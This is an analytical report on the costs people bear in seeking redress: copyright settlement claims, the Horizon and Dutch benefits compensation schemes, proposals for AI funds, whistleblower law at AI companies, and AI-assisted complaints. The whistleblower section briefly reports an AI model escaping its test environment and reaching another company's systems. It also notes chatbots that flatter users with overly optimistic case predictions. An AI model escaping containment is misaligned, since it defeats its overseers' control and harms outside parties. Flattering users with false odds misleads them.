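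Only about 7 percent of the roughly seven million works in the pirate collections were eligible. A book needed a timely US copyright registration to qualify, so many authors were excluded because they or their publishers had not filed a form years before anyone knew of the piracy. They can still sue on their own, but without timely registration they cannot get the fixed damages that make a lawsuit worthwhile. The publisher Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for books it failed to register, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

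Rightsholders could face more work even after filing a claim. By default, author and publisher split the money equally, but textbooks had no default split. In a survey of 60 authors, mostly of textbooks, 29 had not yet filed by early January 2026, according to the Textbook & Academic Authors Association's *TAA Shares Results of Survey Seeking Authors’ Experiences Filing Claims* (2026). Ten could not reach their co-authors, and eight did not understand the form.

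Writer Beware reports that authors began to learn in September that publishers had made incorrect claims on their payments, and that the errors were so widespread that the time to dispute them doubled to 60 days. Powers (2026) complained in *Anthropic Settlement* that the administrator still listed seven of her works as disputed although she and her publisher agreed. The first payments, of $2,203.56 per book, were due in the week of November 23. Disputed books must wait for a later round, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website.

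### Compensation schemes in Britain and the Netherlands

Governments have run compensation schemes for people harmed by faulty or unfair computer systems, and two of the largest imposed heavy burdens of their own.

Horizon, accounting software built by Fujitsu, showed money missing from British post offices when none was. From 1999 to 2015 the Post Office made the people who ran the branches repay these shortfalls, and prosecuted hundreds of them. In 2019, 555 people who had run branches settled a group lawsuit for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left them about £12 million, or a little over £20,000 each.

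The Post Office opened a scheme for others in 2020. Applicants had to describe losses that were up to 20 years old, without a publicly funded lawyer to help with the form, and the Post Office, which had accused them, decided what to offer. About 2,400 applied by the original deadline. In 2024 the government introduced a fixed payment of £75,000 for those who did not want a full assessment, and the Post Office wrote to many more former branch operators. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who led the public inquiry, put the number of eligible claimants across the various Horizon schemes at about 10,000 by July 2025, and most of them had evidently still wanted compensation.

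Williams found that the Post Office and its advisers had been needlessly adversarial over larger claims, which lowered settlements. He recommended free legal advice for applicants, and the government agreed. The fixed payment lets people avoid the assessment, but it favours those who lost less than £75,000. Someone who lost £200,000 has to choose between a quick payment and a long dispute, and a bankrupt claimant in their seventies may have to accept less than half of what they are owed.

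The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayment of their childcare benefits, often over small mistakes. It demanded tens of thousands of euros from many of them. Officials chose which applications to check with the help of software that factored in whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

At the end of 2020 the government promised €30,000 to each wronged parent who registered. About 69,000 parents registered, and officials recognized roughly 40,000 as victims. The generous flat payment attracted many people who did not qualify, and officials had to assess them all. Parents with larger losses could ask a separate committee for more, but they had to show how the tax demands had led them to lose a job or a home years earlier. Many waited years for a decision or for their own files, which could arrive heavily redacted. When officials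 missed their deadlines, parents could go to court again to get a decision.

Stricter tests would have kept out some of the unqualified Dutch applicants, but they would also have made the real victims do more work. The ordeal argument is weak here because a parent who has lost a home over a false accusation may find another government form harder to face than someone who lost nothing would.

### Proposals for AI funds and ombudsmen

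Most European proposals for an AI compensation fund would fill gaps left by lawsuits and insurance. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots, with a fund to pay when no policy covered the damage. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission recommended funds for people who have a valid claim but cannot collect because the wrongdoer is unidentified or uninsured. The revised Product Liability Directive allows but does not require countries to use or create compensation schemes for cases where nobody can be held liable, or where the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists. These schemes should preferably not use public money.

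Such a fund would help someone like Anita Herrera, the San Diego worker who won her case but could not collect. It would help people much less if they never learned that software caused the harm or could not afford to prove it.

An ombudsman could help earlier in the process. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, recommended that the UK government explore the idea of an AI ombudsman. One possible model is Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to consumers, investigates complaints itself and can order a bank to pay. An ombudsman with those powers would spare people most of the expense and much of the need to learn the law, but they would still have to realize that something had gone wrong and complain.

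A fund could also ease the claimant's burden of proof. The US program for vaccine injuries presumes that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appear within a set time, and it usually pays the claimant's legal fees for a reasonable claim even if it fails. A similar list would be hard to write for chatbots, because experts do not yet agree on which harms are typical of them. One would be easier to write for software that makes factual errors about people, such as a tenant-screening tool that confuses two people with the same name. The landlord or screening company would also usually have the applicants' contact details, whereas the administrator of the authors' settlement had to assemble half a million addresses from outside sources.

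## Whistleblower channels at AI companies

An employee who reports a danger in time can prevent harm that compensation funds and ombudsmen address only after an AI system has caused it. A single report may protect millions of people who never hear about it, but the employee bears nearly all of the burden of making it. California has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026 and the European Union since August 2026, and US senators have proposed a federal law. None of the leading AI companies publishes how often its staff use its internal reporting channel.

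Suppose an engineer who maintains an AI company's test computers discovers that a model could break out of its test environment and attack other companies. An OpenAI model did this in July 2026 during a test of its hacking skills, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Before the engineer can warn anyone, she has to judge whether the law protects her report, decide where to send it and gather proof. If the company punishes her, she then has to seek a remedy.

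### Which dangers the law covers

Most American whistleblower laws for private companies protect people who report that someone has broken the law, but running a badly isolated test may be legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says it is unclear whether these laws would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government before the Hugging Face break-in. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger protection.

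California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, even if nobody has broken a law. The employee must have good reason to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A report about a chatbot that harmed hundreds of users one at a time would probably not qualify.

SB 53 also protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the most serious safety risks. The engineer keeps the computers running, so she probably isn't covered. She could tell a protected colleague on the safety team, but that would shift the risk to someone who didn't find the problem. SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly and set a lower threshold, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Late amendments to SB 53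 narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Covered employees can also report a violation of SB 53 itself, however small the danger.

US government employees have a broader right. For decades the law has let them report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Courts consider how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm is. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that accidents had increased on a parkway where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. Understaffing a road patrol isn't a crime, but a federal appeals court treated her warning as a disclosure of a danger to public safety. In 2011 an employment board ordered the government to reinstate her, more than six years after it had fired her.

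The standard still excludes general worries, such as a belief that the whole industry is moving too fast. An engineer who can show how a model would escape from its test environment has found a specific danger. Some AI risks may fall in between. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that it was unclear whether a law about public health would cover risks from AI persuasion.

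### Proposals in Congress and protection in Europe

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would bring a version of this standard to AI companies. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report any of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
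- a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced AI system
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger.

They would need only a reasonable belief that one of these had occurred. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to remove the words about failing to respond, which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. An employer could point to any response, even a cosmetic one, and argue that the employee had no protection. They also say that employees would face a double burden of proof, but this seems overstated, because a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate would be enough. A more serious problem is that the company has not yet failed to respond to the flaw on the day the engineer discovers it, so the bill might not protect her first report to her manager.

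PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the bill as still in committee. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the full Senate apparently had not, since *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House version with the one from the Senate's Armed Services Committee. The Senate would have to adopt the amendment, which would then have to survive negotiations with the House. Another bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions.

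According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, more than 20 organizations signed a letter supporting his bill. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic later supported SB 53.

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to violations of the Act. The directive covers only breaches of law, but the Act requires companies that make the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a report of a neglected danger will often be a report of a breach too. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, opened a secure online reporting tool in November 2025, about nine months before Article 87 took effect. An engineer in San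 Francisco could use the tool, but European law probably wouldn't stop an American employer from firing her for it.

| | SB 53 | AI Act, Article 87 | Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Since January 2026 | Since August 2026 | No |
| Who has protection? | Employees who work on the most serious safety risks | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Current and former employees and contractors |
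| Does a legal but dangerous practice count? | Only if it could be catastrophic | No | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately |
| Can they go to the press? | No | Only in limited circumstances | No |

### Choosing a channel

The engineer can report inside the company or to an authority. OpenAI's published policy for internal reports, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), covers misconduct and any good-faith concern that its technology could cause harm. Anthropic's published policy for internal reports covers only suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. According to AIWI, Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not made public.

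| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports? | The compliance team | The executive responsible for the scaling policy |
| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes | Yes |
| Can outsiders use it? | Contractors and others who provide services | Apparently also research partners and outside evaluators |
| Does the company publish usage figures? | No | No |

OpenAI promises more to employees who report misconduct than to those who report a dangerous model. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and provide an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises to tell the employee when the review ends but sets no deadline. In that review, which is not a formal investigation, the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It can pass the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. If an employee's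 managers knew about a flaw and decided to accept the risk, the team could conclude that the process had worked.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) nevertheless calls this the most comprehensive policy any leading AI company has published. It says OpenAI at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But it finds no way to appeal the outcome and no promise of the monthly updates that SB 53 requires. It also says employees probably could not enforce the company's promise not to retaliate, because most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason.

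OpenAI lets staff go to a regulator or Congress without telling the company first. AIWI suggests that reporting internally may be riskier than reporting externally, since internal reporters account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The figure doesn't show this, because most whistleblowers report internally first. Even among people who won awards for tips to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about three-quarters had done so. If 90 percent of whistleblowers report internally, they would make up 90 percent of retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky.

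Where a whistleblower reports can affect their legal rights. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they report to the SEC. Someone who tells only the compliance team has to rely on other laws.

#### How often staff use these channels

AIWI's *AI Companies* finds that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral publish no figures on whistleblower reports or their outcomes. By contrast, a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54 percent published such figures. One AI company responded to AIWI's campaign for openness with a cease-and-desist letter.

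AIWI also interviewed current and former insiders. Many didn't know about their company's channel or didn't understand it, and some suspected that it was useless or a trap. One former insider said that managers automatically learned when an employee took the training on how to report. AIWI campaigns on this issue and doesn't say how many people it interviewed, so the interviews show likely reasons for silence but not how common silence is.

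A low number of reports would not show that an AI company was safe. Researchers at George Washington University analyzed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies and found that companies with more reports tended to face fewer fines and serious lawsuits. This may simply be because well-run companies are better at encouraging staff to speak.

California should produce the first official count in the United States. Starting in January 2027, SB 53 requires the state's attorney general to publish anonymized information each year about the reports the office has reviewed from employees covered by the law. The law also requires the largest companies to update their directors and officers quarterly on internal reports, so those companies will already have most of the figures they would need to publish.

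### Gathering proof

A report without evidence is easy to dismiss, and OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate one that is too vague. But copying the evidence is also risky, because OpenAI's list of misconduct includes taking its documents outside its computer systems, unless the law protects this, and leaking confidential information to the press. The company has good reasons for these rules, since a stolen model or security plan could be dangerous. An employee would still need a lawyer to tell her which copies the law allows.

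OpenAI says it cannot see any technical data that would identify someone who uses its anonymous line, but the contents of a report may still identify the person who wrote it. The fewer people who know about a flaw, the fewer a manager has to suspect, so anonymity protects an employee least when she is the only one who could report it. Leaving out details would protect her better but make the report less useful.

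### Equity and OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024. At the time, the company required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticize it if they wanted to keep their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and later abandoned the requirement.

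Whistleblowers also asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's confidentiality agreements required staff to get permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such disclosures. That year Senator Grassley wrote to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the agreements, and in October OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy.

Such an agreement can silence a departing employee even if no court would enforce it, because the employee has to decide whether to risk $2 million on a lawyer's opinion that the company cannot take it. An SEC rule makes it illegal to try to impede someone from reporting to the agency, even if the attempt fails. Grassley's bill would prevent employees from signing away their rights, but Gitau and colleagues point out that it doesn't ban agreements that merely frighten people into silence. They recommend copying the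 SEC's rule.

Retaliation is unusually expensive for AI employees because much of their pay is equity. According to self-reported salaries, the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Grassley's bill would award double back pay to an employee who wins a retaliation case, but it doesn't specify whether back pay includes equity. If a court counted only cash, the doubled award would equal 86 to 112 percent of the engineer's normal total pay for the period. That is better than Gitau and colleagues suggest in their criticism, but it wouldn't compensate her for a sharp rise in the value of the equity she lost.

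An engineer on a work visa who blows the whistle may lose her right to stay in the United States, and the bill doesn't mention immigration status. It also doesn't clearly protect people at independent organizations who test a company's models, since they don't work for that company. These testers may find a danger that the company's own staff have missed or ignored, and the company can retaliate by ending their access to its models.

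### Two disputed dismissals

Devin Kim, an early employee of Elon Musk's company xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Kim blames his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba. According to the lawsuit, Musk expected proper safety testing, but Ba ignored those instructions and rejected Kim's proposals for the chatbot Grok. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on safety. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

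Kim's lawsuit alleges he warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". The wording probably reflects a gap in the law. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of illegal conduct, and SB 53 took effect more than three months after his dismissal. Someone worried about weapons of mass destruction therefore had to describe the problem as a future violation of the law.

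In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who, in the previous few weeks, had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accuses her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues see the case as a warning to everyone still at the company, because almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

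The timing in both cases is suspicious, but it doesn't settle either. People whose job is to object to risky launches will often have objected to something shortly before they leave, whatever their reason for leaving. California's general whistleblower law already deals with this problem by having courts presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer provides evidence of another reason. Gitau and colleagues want the same rule in federal law. The rule would also cover some justified dismissals at first, but the employer has the records and can use them to defend itself.

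### Winning a retaliation case

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees who report fraud at public companies, has the longest relevant record. The law professor Richard Moberly studied its first three years and found that employees won 3.6 percent of the cases that government investigators decided and 6.5 percent of those that went on to an administrative judge. These rates exclude settlements, and some of the losing employees presumably had weak cases.

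Many others lost for reasons unrelated to whether the employer had retaliated. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, according to two senators whom Gitau and colleagues cite. In many of the dismissed cases, the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company, and the department held that the law didn't cover subsidiaries. Congress changed the law in 2010, so these early results are a poor guide to an employee's chances today. They still show how much a narrow definition of "employee", like the one in California's SB 53, can matter.

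Under Grassley's bill, the engineer would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. She would have to prove only that her report contributed to the dismissal. If she won, she could get her job back, double back pay with interest, and damages that include her legal fees. The company could not force her into private arbitration.

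The bill may also set a deadline that employees could easily miss. It gives them up to six years to sue, but only after they have complained to the department, and it borrows the procedure for that complaint from an aviation law with a 90-day deadline. An engineer who spent four months looking for a new job before calling a lawyer might find that she had already lost the right to complain.

### Who pays and who benefits

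For a rough estimate of the engineer's costs, suppose she earns $557,000 a year and has $2 million in equity that the company might try to withhold.

| Cost | Assumption | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | 10 hours at $500 an hour | $5,000 |
| Lost pay | 25 percent chance of losing a year's pay | $139,000 |
| Lost equity | 5 percent chance of losing all of it | $100,000 |
| Total | | $244,000 |

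The assumptions are invented, and the table leaves out stress and damage to her reputation. The right to double back pay helps surprisingly little. If she won only 6.5 percent of the time, as employees did before administrative judges in the early Sarbanes-Oxley cases, that right would be worth about $18,000 to her on average.

A 25 percent chance of dismissal may be too high or too low. In a 2020 survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, 79 percent of US employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44 percent three years earlier. But retaliation can mean anything from exclusion to dismissal, and such a large jump suggests that the answers depend heavily on circumstances or on how the survey was done. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied major American corporate frauds. Of the publicly named employees who had exposed one, 82 percent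 said the company had fired them, forced them out or substantially changed their duties. Those were the most serious cases, and the study would not include people who reported quietly and kept their jobs.

Now suppose the engineer's report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would do $1 billion of damage. The report is then worth $1 million on average, four times what it costs her. But almost all of that benefit goes to other people, whereas a patient who appeals against an insurer's refusal weighs the cost against money she may receive herself.

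#### Rewards for tips

The SEC deals with this problem by paying for tips. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. A 5 percent chance of a $5 million award would cover the engineer's average costs. In the year to September 2024, the agency awarded $255 million to 47 people.

Rewards seem to bring in information. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where a law lets people who report fraud against the government share the money recovered. In other industries, they exposed 14 percent. The industries differ in other ways, which may explain part of the gap.

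Rewards also attract worthless tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips that year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Very few tips lead to an award, though some of the others help investigators.

An employee of an AI company can sometimes use the SEC's whistleblower award scheme, for example by reporting that the company misled investors about its safety testing. If the company told investors nothing about the testing, the employee has no obvious route to an award. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers a reward, and designing one would be hard because the SEC can pay a share of a fine, but a warning that prevents a disaster may not produce a fine.

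### When one report is enough

Low use does less damage to a whistleblower channel than to an appeals system. When 5 percent of wrongly refused patients appeal, at least 95 percent of the errors remain. But if 20 employees know about the same danger and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

This calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but colleagues usually have similar equity and remember what happened to the last person who complained. In the next table, the chance of reporting varies between companies but still averages 5 percent.

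| Each employee's chance of reporting | Chance of at least one report among 20 |
|---|---|
| 5 percent at every company | 64% |
| 10 percent at half of companies, zero at the rest | 44% |
| 50 percent at one company in ten, zero at the rest | 10% |

If all 20 always made the same choice, the chance would be 5 percent, the same as with a single witness. A restrictive exit agreement is so damaging because it frightens everyone at once. A promise of protection could have the opposite effect if employees believe it.

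People may also stay silent because they expect a colleague to speak. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each employee considers preventing a disaster twice as important as avoiding the personal consequences of reporting the danger. A lone witness will report. With two identical witnesses, neither knows whether the other will act. In the model's equilibrium, each reports half the time, so the chance of at least one report is 75 percent. With 20 witnesses, each reports only 3.6 percent of the time, and the chance falls to 52 percent. Real people are not identical, and some feel a duty to act whatever others do, but the model explains why telling more people about a danger doesn't guarantee that anyone will report it.

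Employees can reduce this problem by acting together. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking about risks that were not yet illegal. It is harder for a company to punish 13 people than one, and when employees sign together, none of them has to go first.

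AI companies have good security reasons to limit who knows about their most dangerous capabilities, but this secrecy makes reports less likely and whistleblowers easier to identify. If each person who knows has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting, cutting the group from 20 people to five lowers the chance of at least one report from 64 percent to 23 percent.

A report also has to reach someone who will act on it. If there is a 64 percent chance that somebody reports the flaw and a 25 percent chance that the recipient fixes it, the channel prevents the harm 16 percent of the time. More reports could also make a fix more likely, because a second witness makes the first more credible. Mandatory incident reports and outside audits avoid part of the problem, since they don't depend on an employee taking the risk of reporting.

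## What happens when AI makes complaining cheap

A chatbot can help an engineer at an AI company write up a safety flaw, but it can't stop the company from firing her for reporting it. Many other people never complain because they can't write the complaint or don't know where to send it, and language models remove much of that burden. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the share of US federal civil cases in which the plaintiff has no lawyer has risen by half, and complaints bodies in Europe and Australia have record caseloads. More of these US plaintiffs also reach settlements, but courts dismiss complaints that look AI-written more often than others. In some places the backlog is growing quickly.

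### Which costs fall

Justice Adam Hatcher is president of Australia's Fair Work Commission, the tribunal that handles most disputes over dismissal. He tried ChatGPT and found that it could prepare an unfair dismissal application and a witness statement in less than ten minutes, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. Chatbots also tell people which rule applies and who enforces it. Some users may learn for the first time that what happened to them was a legal wrong, though the other burdens of complaining hardly change.

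| Cost | What a chatbot can do | What the person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Write the complaint in minutes | Check that it is accurate |
| Finding the rule | Explain the law and the deadlines | Notice if the explanation is wrong |
| Finding the right body | Suggest where to complain | Start again if the suggestion is wrong |
| Proof | List useful documents | Get payslips, medical records or the company's files |
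| Waiting | Almost nothing | Manage without the money or the job |
| Retaliation and lawsuits | Describe the legal protections | Take the risk |
| Enforcement | Draft a demand for payment | Find the other side's assets |

Bad advice from AI can also add costs. *Landmark AI victory in Fair Work Commission* (McNamara, 2026) reports that AI helped a worker win a dispute over casual employment at the commission. But another worker's use of AI cost them A$1,230, according to Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*.

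### Who newly files

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model the choice facing someone with a legal problem. The person picks the option that is worth most on average:

- Hiring a lawyer is worth the chance of winning with a lawyer times the value of the claim, minus the lawyer's fee.
- Acting alone is worth the (lower) chance of winning alone times the value of the claim, minus the cost of drafting.
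- Giving up is worth nothing.

Suppose a lawyer charges $10,000 and wins 60 percent of the time, while a person acting alone wins 20 percent of the time and spends $2,000 worth of effort on drafting. Suppose AI then cuts that effort to $400 worth.

| Value of the claim | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Under $2,000 | Gives up | Gives up |
| $2,000 to $10,000 | Gives up | Acts alone |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | Acts alone | Acts alone |
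| $20,000 to $24,000 | Hires a lawyer | Acts alone |
| Over $24,000 | Hires a lawyer | Hires a lawyer |

The new self-represented litigants are therefore a mix of people who would have given up and people who would have paid a lawyer. Those who would have paid a lawyer become only a third as likely to win, but they are better off on average. With a claim of $22,000, acting alone is worth $4,000, while hiring the lawyer is worth $3,200. So a falling success rate doesn't by itself mean that AI has harmed the people who file.

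The calculation assumes that people know their chances. If a chatbot convinces someone with a 2 percent chance of winning $10,000 that the chance is 20 percent, they will spend $400 worth of effort on a claim worth $200 on average. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports that Zoe Bright, an executive director at the Fair Work Commission, told Australian senators that AI tools can give people "unrealistically optimistic predictions" about their cases.

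### Self-represented plaintiffs in US federal courts

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared about 2.8 million federal civil cases from before and after ChatGPT's release, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33 percent to 16.94 percent, and reached 22.3 percent in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. These plaintiffs filed 6,423 cases in an average quarter, up from 4,152, while cases with lawyers fell from 31,654 to 30,637. Even if that entire fall came from people choosing to sue without a lawyer, it would explain less than half of the increase in self-represented cases. Most of the rest would be people who previously wouldn't have sued, unless new clients replaced some of those who dropped their lawyers.

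Defendants in federal court have not become more likely to appear without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, count 39,167 cases with a self-represented plaintiff in fiscal 2025, about twice the earlier average, while cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from an average of 4,650 to 3,896. These figures don't show whether fewer people now lose debt-collection lawsuits by default, because most of those lawsuits are in state courts.

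The growth is also not mainly among the poorest plaintiffs. The share of self-represented plaintiffs whom courts excused from paying the filing fee in advance fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. Together with the quarterly averages, this implies that cases with a fee waiver grew by about 30 percent and those without one by about 70 percent.

#### How the study flags AI-written complaints

Nobody recorded which plaintiffs used AI, so Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of it in the text of 12,842 complaints. They came from the two large categories with the steepest increases, civil rights cases and a mixed group of cases under other federal statutes. Three features tend to distinguish AI-written text:

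- sentences of more uniform length
- more of the words that language models overuse
- a more varied vocabulary.

The study ranks every complaint on each feature and flags those whose average rank is in roughly the top quarter. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also score that high, so the relevant measure is the increase in the flagged share. That share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote freely and by 4.3 points among those on a court's standard form, which leaves less room for pasted text.

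The flag can wrongly catch people who write this way unaided, and it will probably miss those who use a chatbot for research but write in their own words. It is best at catching people who paste in a chatbot's draft with few changes, who may also be the least careful users.

Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI detector, Pangram, on 200 randomly chosen federal complaints from each year, including some by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022. The flagged share rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that such detectors are unreliable and that the benchmark behind this one did not include legal text. But the 800 older complaints are legal text, and the detector raised only one false alarm on them. Missed AI text is a more likely problem, and would mean that the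 true share is higher.

#### How the flagged complaints fared

The plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in the sample in 79.4 percent of flagged complaints, compared with 70.2 percent of unflagged ones. AI is therefore not just helping habitual litigants file more. The flagged complaints also looked more professional, with a median of 6 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.4.

The flagged cases still did worse in court. Judges dismissed 61.1 percent of those that had ended, compared with 53.6 percent of the unflagged ones. Few cases of either kind reached a judgment, and plaintiffs won about 3 of the 47 flagged ones and 28 of the 333 others, too few to compare.

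Cohen-Sasson suggests several explanations. Federal judges want plausible facts, and a chatbot is better at supplying citations than at getting its user to give a clear account of what happened. Easier drafting also lets people file weaker cases, and a chatbot that agrees with everything may persuade them that a weak case is strong. Many recent cases are also still open, and hopeless ones tend to end first. None of this shows that a given plaintiff would have done better without AI, since many plaintiffs would not have filed at all.

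Across all self-represented cases, outcomes have barely changed. Among cases that ended within 180 days of filing, Shah and Levy found that judges dismissed about 60 percent before ChatGPT and 63 percent after, while settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent. The two studies are compatible. Flagged complaints were only about a sixth of the finished cases Cohen-Sasson compared, so their 7.5-point higher dismissal rate raises the overall rate by just over one point.

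### Whether AI caused the rise

Everyone in the United States got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no group of ordinary litigants without access to compare against. A before-and-after comparison can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of anything else that changed over those years. Cohen-Sasson says the results don't prove cause, and Shah and Levy say the same about theirs.

Zhang and colleagues compare ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal districts. Prisoners generally can't use chatbots freely, but a new court fee or a local backlog would affect both groups. By fiscal 2025, self-representation in ordinary cases had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier trend. All three authors work for micro1, which produces some of the legal AI benchmarks they cite, but the court results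 don't depend on those benchmarks.

A weakness of the comparison is that about nine in ten prisoners already had no lawyer. If hard times made lawyers unaffordable for everyone, that share could hardly rise, and the gap between the two groups would change much as it did.

The kinds of cases in which self-representation rose are better evidence. It rose most where the plaintiff has to write a long account of the facts, as in civil rights cases, where it went from 26 to 38 percent. It hardly changed in intellectual property cases and fell in Social Security appeals, where representatives with capped fees handle most claims. Filings in California's small claims courts, which use a one-page form, did not rise.

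The Georgetown Law critic proposes two other causes, household debt and the retreat of federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf. Debt fits the data poorly because people who fall behind on their bills become defendants, and the increase is among plaintiffs. Financial hardship should also have brought more small claims and more fee waivers per plaintiff.

The retreat of federal enforcement is harder to rule out as a cause. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the relative increase was 1.5 points in fiscal 2024 and 6.6 points in fiscal 2025, a year that fell mostly after the change of administration in January 2025. Fewer federal civil rights cases could lead more people to bring their own, and would not affect prisoners' petitions in the same way. AI is still probably the main cause, since the overall share had already risen to 14.5 percent in 2024, but nobody has measured how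 much of the increase AI caused.

### Complaints bodies and tribunals

Outside the American courts, the increases are just as large and the evidence about their cause is thinner.

| Body | Measured increase | What officials say about AI |
|---|---|---|
| European Ombudsman | From 2,264 complaints in 2024 to 3,490 in 2025 | Partly responsible |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | From 555 complaints in 2024 to 2,725 in 2025 | Linked to the increase |
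| Australia's Fair Work Commission | From just over 30,000 applications a year until 2023 to 44,075 in 2024–25 | The main cause |
| Australian Financial Complaints Authority | Up 23 percent in a year, to more than 30,000 in early 2026 | Consumers use it more, and it can slow cases down |
| UK employment tribunals | Claims up 39 percent in a year | Adds to the number and complexity of submissions |

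Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions, rose in 2025. European Ombudsman (2026) attributes the increase partly to AI tools that suggest the office to people with a problem. Many of these suggestions are wrong. According to the Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025*, complaints outside its powers, often about national authorities, rose by 62 percent to 2,249. That is about 860 more than the year before, or 70 percent of the total increase. Some of the remaining increase came from mass complaints about political events, which may have nothing to do with AI. The Ombudsman opened 492 inquiries, up from 415, so valid complaints seem to have increased too, though much more slowly.

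The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, had a similar experience. Most of the new complaints it received were inadmissible, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*.

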